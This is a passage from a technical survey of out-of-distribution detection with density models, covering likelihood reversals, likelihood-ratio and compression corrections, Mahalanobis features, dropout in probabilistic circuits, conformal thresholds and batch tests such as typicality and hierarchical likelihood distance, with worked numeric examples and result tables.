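The entropy identity applies to any density, including those of circuits and KDEs. The simplest circuit for colour images has one product node and a normal leaf for each pixel value. We can estimate how this circuit would score SVHN after being fitted to CIFAR-10, using the variances that Nalisnick and colleagues report. SVHN's variance is 80%, 89% and 79% of CIFAR-10's in the three colour channels. If the means were equal, each value would raise SVHN's average log-density by half the fractional shortfall in variance. Over 1,024 pixels, this would give SVHN an average log-density about 267 higher than CIFAR-10's. Because neighbouring pixels are similar, log-density varies a great deal between images, so the difference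 in averages doesn't tell us the AUC.

Larger circuits may do better because they can represent relationships between pixels, but typical sets affect them too. In the RAT-SPN that Peharz and colleagues trained on MNIST, each component has its highest log-density, −720, where every pixel equals the mean of its leaf. If a component has a weight of one in a billion, the circuit must give this image of means a log-density of at least −720 − 21 = −741. Only about 5% of real test digits had log-densities above −850. The circuit therefore gives a smooth, artificial image a higher density than it gives nearly all real digits.

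Kernel density estimators (KDEs) can give unfamiliar inputs high likelihood when the data has many features, though Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato suggest that they might avoid this when it has few. If training examples come from a standard normal distribution over 784 features, the centre of the distribution is about 28 units from each of them, while a new sample is about 40 units away. A KDE with normal kernels will then almost always give the centre a higher likelihood than the new sample, whatever the bandwidth.

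Having few features does not fully prevent this problem either. With 11 features, as in the wine data, a correct standard normal model gives its own samples an average log-density of −15.6. Data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1 average −10.2, which is higher than almost all of the model's own samples score. Unfamiliar wines with average values for every measurement could therefore receive unusually high likelihoods and pass as familiar.

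Coupling layers are specific to flows, so RAT-SPNs and generative forests don't have them, and a RAT-SPN's random splits ignore which pixels are neighbours. This removes one known cause of the reversal, though others remain. Tabular features also tend to carry more meaning than single pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on each class in turn of two particle physics datasets and treated the other class as unfamiliar. The AUCs were 0.84 and 0.71 on the first dataset and 0.73 and 0.88 on the second, so the familiar class tended to get the higher likelihood whichever class the flow was trained on, but the separation was far from perfect.

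Changes of coordinates only partly affect forests. If we replace sugar with its logarithm, a tree can make the same splits at converted thresholds and predict the same labels. The densities inside the leaves still change, and so does the ranking of inputs by p(x). A KDE's label predictions can change too, because the distances between its training examples change.

The digit experiments with circuits and forests can't show that these models avoid the reversal, because every experiment trained on MNIST, the easy direction. Even the flows that failed badly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN reached an AUC of at least 0.9996 when trained on MNIST and tested on clothing. We would therefore expect the GeF+ result of 0.992 on foreign digits whether or not GeF+ has the same weakness.

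A direct test would be to train a circuit on CIFAR-10 and score SVHN images by p(x). Ventola and colleagues trained on SVHN and measured label entropy in their colour experiment, so it doesn't show how p(x) would behave in this test. Training a circuit on Fashion-MNIST and scoring MNIST would be easier, and Peharz and colleagues have already trained RAT-SPNs on both datasets.

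## Scores that correct the raw likelihood

Smooth areas and plain backgrounds can give an image a high likelihood even when its content is unfamiliar. Researchers have tried to remove this effect by changing the score while keeping the density model. A simple option is to flag an input if its log-likelihood is far from the average in either direction. When Serrà and colleagues tried this with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the ROC AUC for SVHN house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.845. But the AUC for CelebA faces fell from 0.621 to 0.458, because the faces' log-likelihoods tended to be closer to the average than those of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

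Two corrections from 2019 instead compare p(x) with the probability of the same input under a more general model.

### Likelihood ratios

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues score an input by

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where a low value is suspicious. The density p₀ comes from a background model, which has the same architecture as the main model but learns from corrupted copies of the training data. To corrupt an input, they replace a random share of its values, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys detailed patterns but keeps overall statistics, such as how much of an image is black.

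The method assumes that each input consists of independent background and meaningful parts, so its log-likelihood is the sum of a term for each part. If both models fit the background equally well, subtracting one model's log-likelihood from the other's cancels the background terms and leaves only the difference on the meaningful part.

For example, suppose 400 of the 784 pixels in a picture of a shirt are background, compared with 650 of 784 in a picture of a handwritten digit. Both models give each background pixel a log-probability of −0.05. On the rest of the shirt, the main model averages −3 per pixel and the background model −3.5. On the rest of the digit, both average −4. The main model's log-likelihood is then −1,172 for the shirt and about −569 for the digit, so the digit looks more familiar. The log ratio is 192 for the shirt and 0 for the digit, which correctly ranks the shirt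 higher.

Results on real images were similar. With an autoregressive model trained on clothing, the log ratios clustered around 0 for handwritten digits and were mostly positive for clothing. The table gives ROC AUCs for the better of two versions of the background model.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
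| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| DNA of known bacteria | DNA of bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The DNA test is the most realistic of the three and had the smallest improvement. At a true-positive rate of 80%, the false-positive rate was still 47%.

Ren and colleagues used some unfamiliar data to choose the corruption rate, but did not train on it. They used grey versions of CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 test and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA test. The final DNA test used bacteria discovered after 2016. A developer without such examples can simulate them, but the chosen rate then depends on the simulation. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that methods trained with perturbed inputs as stand-ins for outliers fail on certain datasets, and proposed a ratio that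 needs only the original model.

Likelihood ratios suit probabilistic circuits. If both models are circuits, each can compute the exact density of an incomplete input, and dividing one density by the other cancels the units. This makes it easier to compare the scores of inputs with different missing features, although the spread of the scores may still depend on which features are missing.

But a ratio also removes any evidence of unfamiliarity that lowers both densities by the same factor. For example, suppose the background density for the two-feature circuit worked by hand earlier is the product of its single-feature densities, p₀(x) = p(x1) p(x2), which ignores the relationship between the features.

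| Point | log p(x) | p(x)/p₀(x) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −3.0 | 1.2 |
| (3, 0) | −7.0 | 0.09 |
| (20, 20) | −292 | 1.4 |

The ratio correctly picks out (3, 0), an unusual combination of common values. But it gives its highest score to (20, 20), which is 17 standard deviations from the nearest component in each feature, because p and p₀ are both tiny there. With this background, the detector would need a separate check for extreme values.

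### Subtracting the compressed length

The correction proposed by Serrà and colleagues uses an ordinary image compressor instead of a second trained model. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the size of the losslessly compressed image in bits. They divide both terms by the number of values in the image. A high S is suspicious.

The score is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the background model. A lossless compressor that needs L bits for an image implicitly assigns it a probability of 2^(−L). Simple images get a high probability from both the generative model and the compressor, so subtracting one log-probability from the other removes much of the advantage that simple images have in raw likelihood.

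An autoregressive model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.21 bits per value on new CIFAR-10 photographs and only 1.19 on SVHN house numbers. Suppose a good compressor needs 4.4 and 2.6 bits per value for the same images, and a weaker one needs 5.0 and 4.2.

| Image | −log₂ p(x) | S with the good compressor | S with the weak compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 2.21 | 2.21 − 4.4 = −2.19 | 2.21 − 5.0 = −2.79 |
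| SVHN house number | 1.19 | 1.19 − 2.6 = −1.41 | 1.19 − 4.2 = −3.01 |

The house number has a higher raw likelihood than the image of the kind the model was trained on. With the good compressor, the house number also has the higher S, so the detector ranks it as more likely to be out-of-distribution. Its S is higher because the model uses only 1.41 fewer bits per value than the compressor on the house number, compared with 2.19 fewer on the other image. The weak compressor does not correct the ranking because its compressed lengths for the two images differ by only 0.8 bits, less than the 1.02-bit gap in likelihood.

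The choice of compressor mattered in the experiments too. For Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUC for detecting MNIST was 0.493 with JPEG2000, 0.841 with PNG and 0.997 with FLIF, the newest of the three. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, however, JPEG2000 did better than FLIF, with AUCs of 0.974 and 0.950.

The correction helped less when the unfamiliar images were about as complex as the familiar ones. The table gives AUCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain photographs from more classes, some of which overlap with CIFAR-10's.

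| Images tested | Glow, raw | Glow, corrected | Autoregressive, raw | Autoregressive, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The last row should be close to 0.5, because those images come from the same source as the training images. But Serrà and colleagues compared each test set with the training images themselves, and Glow gave these better scores than new images from the same source. Some of Glow's apparent success on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from its better scores on images it was trained on.

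The method is less convenient for tabular data. A general-purpose compressor can barely compress a row of eleven wine measurements, so a developer would have to build a background model instead.

### Densities on learned features

Another approach fits the density to the internal features of a trained classifier instead of the raw input. These features respond more to the objects in an image than to the smoothness of its background. A common version fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, with one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. If φ(x) is the feature vector and μ_c the mean for class c, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

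d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The log-density under class c is −d(x, c)/2 plus a constant, so flagging inputs far from every class is the same as flagging inputs with a low density under every class. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which familiar data vary little. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 0.01, moving one unit from the class mean adds 1 to the squared distance along the first feature and 100 along the second.

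The result depends on which network layer the features come from. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, found that shallow layers worked best for some medical images and deep layers for ImageNet. Their method, PRISM, joins features from several depths into one vector and finds the 512 directions in which familiar data vary most. It then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part of the vector that lies outside them. The product is no longer a log-density, but it can detect vectors that are unusual within those directions as well as vectors that depart from them.

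Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with 22 other detectors that use a trained classifier. The table gives mean ROC AUCs for four of the methods.

| Detector | Natural images | Medical images | Industrial images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.815 | 0.578 | 0.731 | 0.708 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.808 | 0.835 | 0.953 | 0.865 |
| Mahalanobis distance, layers weighted using OOD examples | 0.748 | 0.984 | 0.938 | 0.890 |
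| PRISM | 0.904 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.939 |

The best competitor overall, a refined Mahalanobis distance, reached 0.891. The version that learned its layer weights from OOD examples was the best on medical images, but its AUC on ImageNet was only 0.544. Layer weights that worked best for one kind of OOD image often worked poorly for another.

Learned features can also lack the information the detector needs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUC of only 0.537. The features the network had learned for telling cats from airplanes and trucks were nearly the same for dogs as for cats.

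Even when the information is present, irrelevant features can obscure it. For ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose how many combined features to keep, which raised the Mahalanobis AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. Choosing features this way isn't possible in deployment, and the features that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

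A more accurate density on the features doesn't necessarily improve detection either. Li and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the estimated covariances with the identity matrix. The model fitted in-distribution data worse at every step, but it detected out-of-distribution images better.

### Disagreement between density models

The corrections so far rely on the density from a single trained model. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato argue that no score built on such an unreliable likelihood can be robust. They train M versions of a model that all explain the training data and measure how much their likelihoods for an input differ. If w_m is model m's share of the total likelihood, their score is

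D(x) = 1 / Σ w_m².

The score equals M if all M models give the input the same likelihood, and 1 if a single model accounts for all of the likelihood, so a low score suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. Suppose three models give one input log-likelihoods of −1,000, −1,000.5 and −1,001, and give another −900, −910 and −925. The first input scores 2.6 and the second 1.0. The second is therefore more suspicious by this score, even though every model gives it a far higher likelihood.

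Wang and colleagues suggest that a better test may fix the failures without a better model. A likelihood test can fail even if the model is well calibrated, because of the typical-set mismatch.

WAIC averages an input's log-likelihood over several models and subtracts the variance, so disagreement between the models lowers the score. Published results for it are hard to reconcile. For detecting MNIST after training on clothing images, Serrà and colleagues list an AUC of 0.766, but Ren and colleagues measured 0.221 with five autoregressive models.

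### Dropout inside a circuit

Training several models takes a lot of computation, and Ventola and colleagues get a similar kind of disagreement from a single circuit. Monte Carlo dropout, a common method for neural networks, repeats a prediction many times, removing random connections each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. Their method, tractable dropout inference, calculates this variation directly, in one pass from the circuit's leaves to its root.

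Each input to a sum node disappears with probability p and stays with probability q = 1 − p. Let δ be 1 if the input stays and 0 if it disappears. For an input N, the average of (δN)² is q(Var[N] + E[N]²), and the squared average of δN is q²E[N]². Subtracting the second from the first gives the variance of one term:

Var[δN] = q(Var[N] + p E[N]²).

If the inputs are independent, the sum node's variance adds these terms, each multiplied by its squared weight:

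Var[S] = q Σ wᵢ²(Var[Nᵢ] + p E[Nᵢ]²).

Otherwise, the formula also includes q² wᵢ wⱼ Cov[Nᵢ, Nⱼ] for every pair of different inputs. The average output is E[S] = q Σ wᵢ E[Nᵢ].

Take the sum node for class 1 in the circuit worked by hand, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. At the point (0, 0), its inputs are 0.1592 and 0.00002. Neither has any variance, because dropout affects only sum nodes and these inputs are products of leaves. With p = 0.1,

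Var[S] = 0.9 × 0.1 × [(0.6 × 0.1592)² + (0.4 × 0.00002)²] = 0.00082.

The standard deviation is 0.029 and the average output is 0.086, so the relative uncertainty is 33%. At (1.5, 1.5), midway between the two components, both inputs are 0.0168 and the relative uncertainty is 24%.

The node's output is therefore more uncertain at (0, 0), although its density there is nearly six times higher. One component supplies almost all of the density at (0, 0), so losing it changes the output drastically, whereas at (1.5, 1.5) the other component remains. Making both of the node's inputs a thousand times smaller would leave the relative uncertainty unchanged. This variance measures how much the output depends on a few connections, not how rare the data point is.

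Uncertainty grows when a product node combines inputs. For independent inputs,

Var[P] = Π(Var[Nᵢ] + E[Nᵢ]²) − Π E[Nᵢ]².

If two independent inputs each have a relative uncertainty of 33%, their product has a relative uncertainty of 48%. The method uses the averages and variances at the top of the circuit to approximate the average label probabilities under dropout. Exact covariances can be hard to compute when nodes share inputs, but Ventola and colleagues derive a formula for random sum-product networks. For other circuits, the method can use bounds or ignore the covariances.

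### What the dropout experiment measured

Ventola and colleagues trained random sum-product networks on SVHN and applied dropout with p = 0.1 only at prediction time. They then calculated the entropy of the label probabilities for three sets of colour photographs. The area score in the table is the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector flags, averaged over all entropy thresholds.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
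|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Circuit with tractable dropout inference | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Circuit with 100 random dropout passes | 68.5 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Simple neural network | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Simple neural network with 100 random dropout passes | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |

One pass gave most of the gain from 100 random passes. But the area score is not a ROC AUC, because it doesn't count false alarms. A detector that flagged every image would score 100, so an increase in entropy on all images, familiar or not, would raise the score.

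The error rates at particular thresholds are more convincing. At its best threshold for separating the two datasets, the plain circuit wrongly rejected 28.7% of the familiar SVHN images and missed 21.8% of the unfamiliar LSUN images. With dropout inference and a threshold of 0.6, it wrongly rejected 13.2% and missed 10.2%. Both error rates fell by more than half, so dropout inference improved the separation.

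This experiment measured predictive entropy rather than input density, so its conclusion that circuits "don't know what they don't know" doesn't directly contradict the likelihood histograms of Peharz and colleagues. Flows trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 well by likelihood, so p(x) from circuits trained on SVHN might also have worked without correction. Ventola and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may not be the best measure and leave alternatives to future work.

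Li and colleagues raise a more general objection to detecting unfamiliar inputs through uncertainty about a model's parameters. This uncertainty disappears with unlimited training data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In a test with three ImageNet classes, more training data made this kind of detection worse. Dropout inference avoids the problem because its dropout rate stays fixed regardless of the amount of data. For the same reason, its variance doesn't measure how well the data determine the circuit's weights.

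### The guess behind every correction

According to *Resultant* (2024), the failure of likelihood in unsupervised detection was still unresolved five years after the first corrections. Li and colleagues argue that most detectors answer the wrong question. We want to know p(OOD | x), the probability that an input comes from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, it rises with the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x).

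The training data contain information only about the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct density for the familiar data gives an AUC of about 0.86. A normal model with its mean moved far to the left fits the familiar data very badly but raises the AUC to 0.92, because it ranks larger values as more suspicious and these unfamiliar values tend to be larger. If the unfamiliar data had mean −2, the same model would usually rank them as less suspicious than the familiar data.

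Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites more recent theorems showing that, without assumptions about the distributions, the problem is not learnable in general, even with unlimited training data.

Each correction therefore depends on an assumption about the unfamiliar inputs. Ren and colleagues' ratio works if those inputs share the background statistics of the training data but lack its detailed patterns. The compressor correction works if the trained model outperforms the compressor by less on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Mahalanobis distance works if a classifier's features also distinguish classes it was not trained on.

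Giving the classifier examples of unfamiliar inputs makes the guess more concrete, but no more general. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes.

Le Lan and Dinh defend ratios because using one requires an explicit choice of density for unfamiliar inputs, whereas using raw likelihood implicitly assumes a flat density. A ratio is also unaffected by a change of coordinates. They concede that a ratio still needs "an explicit guess on how the anomalies should be distributed".

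This defence is good when developers know something about the inputs they will receive. A laboratory that identifies bacteria can reasonably expect next year's unknown species to resemble last year's, and Ren and colleagues tuned their background model on that basis. The defence is weaker for a general image classifier, whose users might upload anything.

Unlabelled data from actual use can sometimes replace the guess. Suppose a fraction a of the wines submitted to the white-wine grader are of other types, with density r(x), and the rest follow the white-wine density p(x). A density fitted to all submitted wines would then estimate p₀(x) = (1 − a) p(x) + a r(x), and

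p₀(x)/p(x) = (1 − a) + a r(x)/p(x).

This ranks wines in the same order as r(x)/p(x), the best possible ranking, and nobody has to label the wines or know the value of a. It requires accurate estimates of both densities and enough unfamiliar wines among the submissions, so it can't flag the first red wine that arrives.

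## Setting the alarm threshold and testing batches of inputs

After choosing a score, a developer has to decide how low it can fall before the system raises an alarm. The ROC AUC measures only how well a score ranks inputs, and densities have no fixed scale, so the developer has to set the threshold using the scores of familiar inputs.

Suppose the developer of the white-wine grader can tolerate false alarms on 5% of white wines. The developer sets aside 1,000 white wines before training, computes log p(x) for each with the trained model, and uses the 50th lowest value as the threshold. Any new wine with a lower log-density triggers the alarm. Training wines tend to score higher, so a threshold based on them would flag too many new whites.

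### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse a version of this rule that comes with a guarantee. It compares the score s(x) of a new input with the scores of n held-out calibration inputs:

p-value(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with a score of s(x) or lower) / (n + 1).

If 2 of 99 calibration wines score lower than a new wine, its p-value is 3/100. The system flags an input when the p-value is at most α, the tolerated false-alarm rate.

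The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, which means they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. A new white wine is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the lowest five. This holds even if the density model is badly wrong, but the guarantee covers only false alarms. It would also hold if the score were a random number, and that detector would catch only 5% of the red wines.

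With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an alarm at the 5% level needs at least 19 of them. If unusually high likelihoods are also suspicious, the developer can use any score that is low for both very low and very high likelihoods.

Tractable models can also supply a threshold for inputs with missing features. If a new wine has no sugar reading, a circuit can recompute the log-densities of all the calibration wines without their sugar readings, so that they are comparable with the new wine's. The guarantee still holds as long as the reason the reading is missing has nothing to do with the wine.

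Exchangeability often fails in practice. A familiar class can score lower when it comes from a new producer, as Wu and colleagues found for other sources, and the system then flags it too often. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), a paper on robots, lists environmental changes, operators' behaviour and worn hardware as reasons thresholds set on earlier data may stop working. The remedy is to recalibrate on recent inputs, but if some of those are out of distribution, they will lower the threshold and the system will miss similar inputs.

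### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 5% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With any particular set, the long-run false-alarm rate could be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result that this rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution across calibration sets if scores are continuous, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

With 100 calibration inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, about one developer in 18 would have an actual rate above 15%. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 5%, the actual rate would usually lie between 3.7% and 6.4%. Low targets need more data because the threshold depends on a few extreme inputs. Even with 1,600 inputs and a target of 1%, about 3% of developers would have a rate above 1.5%.

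Bates and colleagues also derive larger p-values that, for a chosen share of calibration sets such as 90%, are valid at every threshold. With 1,000 calibration inputs, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The developer gets a stronger guarantee but detects fewer unfamiliar inputs.

### When most alarms are false

When out-of-distribution inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 1% of inputs are out of distribution, and the detector catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of in-distribution inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 out-of-distribution ones and 495 of the 9,900 in-distribution ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct.

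This detector is good by the usual measure, ROC AUC. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, its AUC is 0.98, close to the AUCs on the wine data. Under the same assumption, lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would reduce the detection rate from 90% to 64%.

| Share of inputs that are out of distribution | Correct alarms at a 5% false-alarm rate | Correct alarms at a 0.5% false-alarm rate |
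|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 93% |
| 1% | 15% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 11% |

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that frequent false positives cause alert fatigue and reduce trust in the system. The problem is usually hard to notice in experiments because they report detection and false alarms separately, or use test sets with far more unfamiliar inputs than a deployed system would receive.

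If inputs arrive in groups, the developer can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. For example, suppose ten wines have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.05, 0.09, 0.2 and five higher values up to 0.91. With α = 0.2, the limits rise in steps of 0.02. The third p-value is below its limit of 0.06, but the fourth exceeds its limit of 0.08 and the later ones exceed theirs, so the procedure flags three wines.

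The p-values depend on one another because they all use the same calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) identifies this dependence as the main difficulty in this setting. If the calibration wines happen to score unusually high, every new wine gets a p-value that is too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below α on average, as long as the familiar test inputs are independent of one another and of the calibration data.

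When unfamiliar inputs are rare, limiting the false discovery rate makes the procedure miss more of them and require more calibration inputs. In the example of 10,000 inputs with 1% out of distribution, a 10% limit would allow only about four false alarms. The procedure would have to use a p-value threshold of about 0.0004 and would catch roughly a third of the unfamiliar inputs. Because the smallest possible p-value with n calibration inputs is 1/(n + 1), it would also need almost 3,000 of them, and with 1,000 it would typically flag nothing.

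The false discovery rate is also an average, so the share of false alarms in any one group can be higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper bounds on the actual share that hold for all thresholds at once. A developer can therefore choose a threshold after seeing the results without losing the guarantee.

### Why a batch reveals more than one input

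Some shifts are too small to detect in single inputs. Suppose log-densities have a standard deviation of σ, and inputs from a new source average 0.2σ lower than familiar ones. If both groups are normally distributed, the ROC AUC for single inputs is only 0.56. But the average of M independent log-densities has a standard deviation of σ/√M, so the same difference is easier to detect in larger batches.

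| Inputs in the batch | Detection at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 25 | 26% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 400 | 99% |

A hospital can use a batch test to check whether a new scanner has changed its images. The test doesn't show which images caused an alarm, so it isn't suited to deciding whether to trust a prediction for the next patient. If only a tenth of the batch comes from the new scanner, the difference in the average is also a tenth as large, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many images.

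Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a standard method for combining p-values, can raise too many false alarms when applied to a batch of conformal p-values. The test adds up −2 log p over the batch and raises an alarm if the total is too high for independent p-values. With a large calibration set and a batch three times its size, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. For one calibration set in ten, the rate exceeds 71.7%. An unlucky calibration set shifts all the p-values in the same direction, so a larger batch doesn't average out the error. They also give a corrected version of the test.

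### The typicality test

Nalisnick and three colleagues propose a batch test for generative models in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. It checks whether a batch lies in the model's typical set, so it can flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For a batch of M inputs, the statistic is

ε̂ = |−(1/M) Σ log p(x) − H|,

where H is the model's entropy. A large ε̂ is suspicious.

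The entropy of a deep generative model has no simple formula, so they estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training data. This worked much better than averaging over images generated by the model. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches of size M, with replacement, from held-out familiar data and compute ε̂ for each batch. The threshold is the 99th percentile of these values.

The table shows how often the test flagged batches of unfamiliar images when it used Glow, the normalising flow that showed the likelihood reversal. NotMNIST contains pictures of letters.

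| Trained on | Tested on | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

False alarms on new images from the training dataset were only 1% to 2%. Ten house numbers are therefore enough to expose the reversal.

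A larger batch doesn't help when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same average log-likelihood. With an autoregressive model trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1% of letter batches at every batch size tried. With Glow trained on CelebA faces, the average for CIFAR photographs was even closer to the estimated entropy than the average for new faces. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of 150-image batches from CIFAR-100.

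The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions of log-densities, can catch some of these cases. In the earlier example with 784 features of unequal spread, the average log-density matched that of the model's own samples, but the log-densities would have a standard deviation of 28 instead of 20. The test could detect this difference in a large enough batch. In the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 experiment, it flagged 89% of batches of 25, compared with 74% for the typicality test, but it flagged no batches of two in any of the experiments.

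### Likelihoods from inside the circuit

A circuit computes a likelihood at every node, but the tests so far use only the value at the root. In August 2026, Bhumika K and colleagues introduced a batch test that compares likelihoods at many nodes with their expected values.

A small example shows why this can help. Suppose a circuit models two independent binary features, x1 and x2, each equal to 1 with probability 0.8. In a new source, x1 equals 1 only 60% of the time, while x2 always equals 1. The average log-likelihood at the root is the same for both sources, because the change in x1 lowers it by as much as the change in x2 raises it. The typicality test therefore can't detect the change, however large the batch is.

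The change does show up in the leaves' average outputs. Each leaf outputs 0.8 when its feature is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0, so its expected output under the circuit is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In the new source, the leaf for x1 averages 0.56 and the leaf for x2 averages 0.8. The distance between the expected and actual averages is √(0.12² + 0.12²) = 0.17.

Bhumika K and colleagues call this the hierarchical likelihood distance. For a batch of T inputs it is

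Δ = ‖μ̂ − μ‖,

where μ̂ lists the average likelihood at each selected node over the batch, and μ lists the expected values under the circuit. They select the leaves and sum nodes, because adding product nodes lowered detection.

Even a batch from the circuit's own distribution will have a distance above zero, by chance. The size of this chance variation depends on Σ, the covariance matrix of the node likelihoods. Writing tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the threshold is approximately

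τ = √[tr(Σ)/T + (z/T) √(2 tr(Σ²))],

with z = 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. In the example, each leaf's output has a variance of 0.0576, which gives a threshold of 0.55/√T. A batch of 10 has a threshold of 0.17, about equal to the true distance. For a batch of 100 the threshold is only 0.055, so the test would almost certainly detect the change.

The formula treats the squared distance as normally distributed, although its true distribution is skewed towards high values. In the example with two leaves, this raises the false-alarm rate for large batches from 5% to about 7%. The approximation improves when the variation is spread over many independent directions.

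The method computes both μ and Σ from the circuit, without held-out data. To find a node's expected likelihood, it marginalises the circuit to that node's features, multiplies the result by the node's distribution, and sums over all possible values. The product is still a tractable circuit if the original is structured-decomposable, meaning that all its product nodes split the features according to one fixed scheme. A random sum-product network that splits the same features in several ways is not structured-decomposable. Computing Σ can take time cubic in the circuit's size for each pair of selected nodes, but the method does this only once, after training.

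The method currently handles only discrete features, for which every node's likelihood lies between 0 and 1. Continuous measurements, such as a wine's acidity, would have to be divided into ranges first.

### Results on five tabular datasets

Bhumika K and colleagues trained each circuit on one class and treated other classes as unfamiliar. The five datasets gave 21 pairs of classes. One dataset covered electric motors, where the circuit learned from healthy motors and the test batches came from ten kinds of fault. Another contained positions from the board game Connect Four, grouped by who wins. The team ran 500 trials for each pair and batch size, with a target of 5% false alarms. The table gives average detection rates.

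| Batch size | Hierarchical likelihood distance | Root likelihood | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 27.6% | 35.2% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 54.2% | 60.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 77.4% | 85.1% |

For single inputs the new distance was useless, since it also flagged 3.7% of familiar ones. For batches of 100 it did far better than the root likelihood. The Connect Four results suggest why. The root likelihood detected only about 34% of unfamiliar batches even at 1,000 positions per batch, while the distance over many nodes reached 100%. The root likelihood's detection rate also varied widely between the three class pairs, as we would expect if it always detected one pair and almost never the other two.

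The root likelihood was at a disadvantage because the comparison used an equally large sample from the circuit for each test batch, which added as much random variation as the batch did. Comparing a batch of 100 with an exact expected value would be about as precise as comparing two batches of 200. With batches of 200, the root likelihood detected 61.9%, so the disadvantage explains only a small part of the gap.

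The results for small batches are less certain. In a separate comparison of node types, leaves and sum nodes together detected 36.9% of batches of 10 and 91.8% of batches of 100, instead of 71.6% and 98.7%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### False alarms from a model that doesn't fit

The threshold limits false alarms for data that follow the circuit's distribution, but real data never follow it exactly. Bhumika K and colleagues measured false alarms on batches sampled from the circuit and on real held-out data from the training class.

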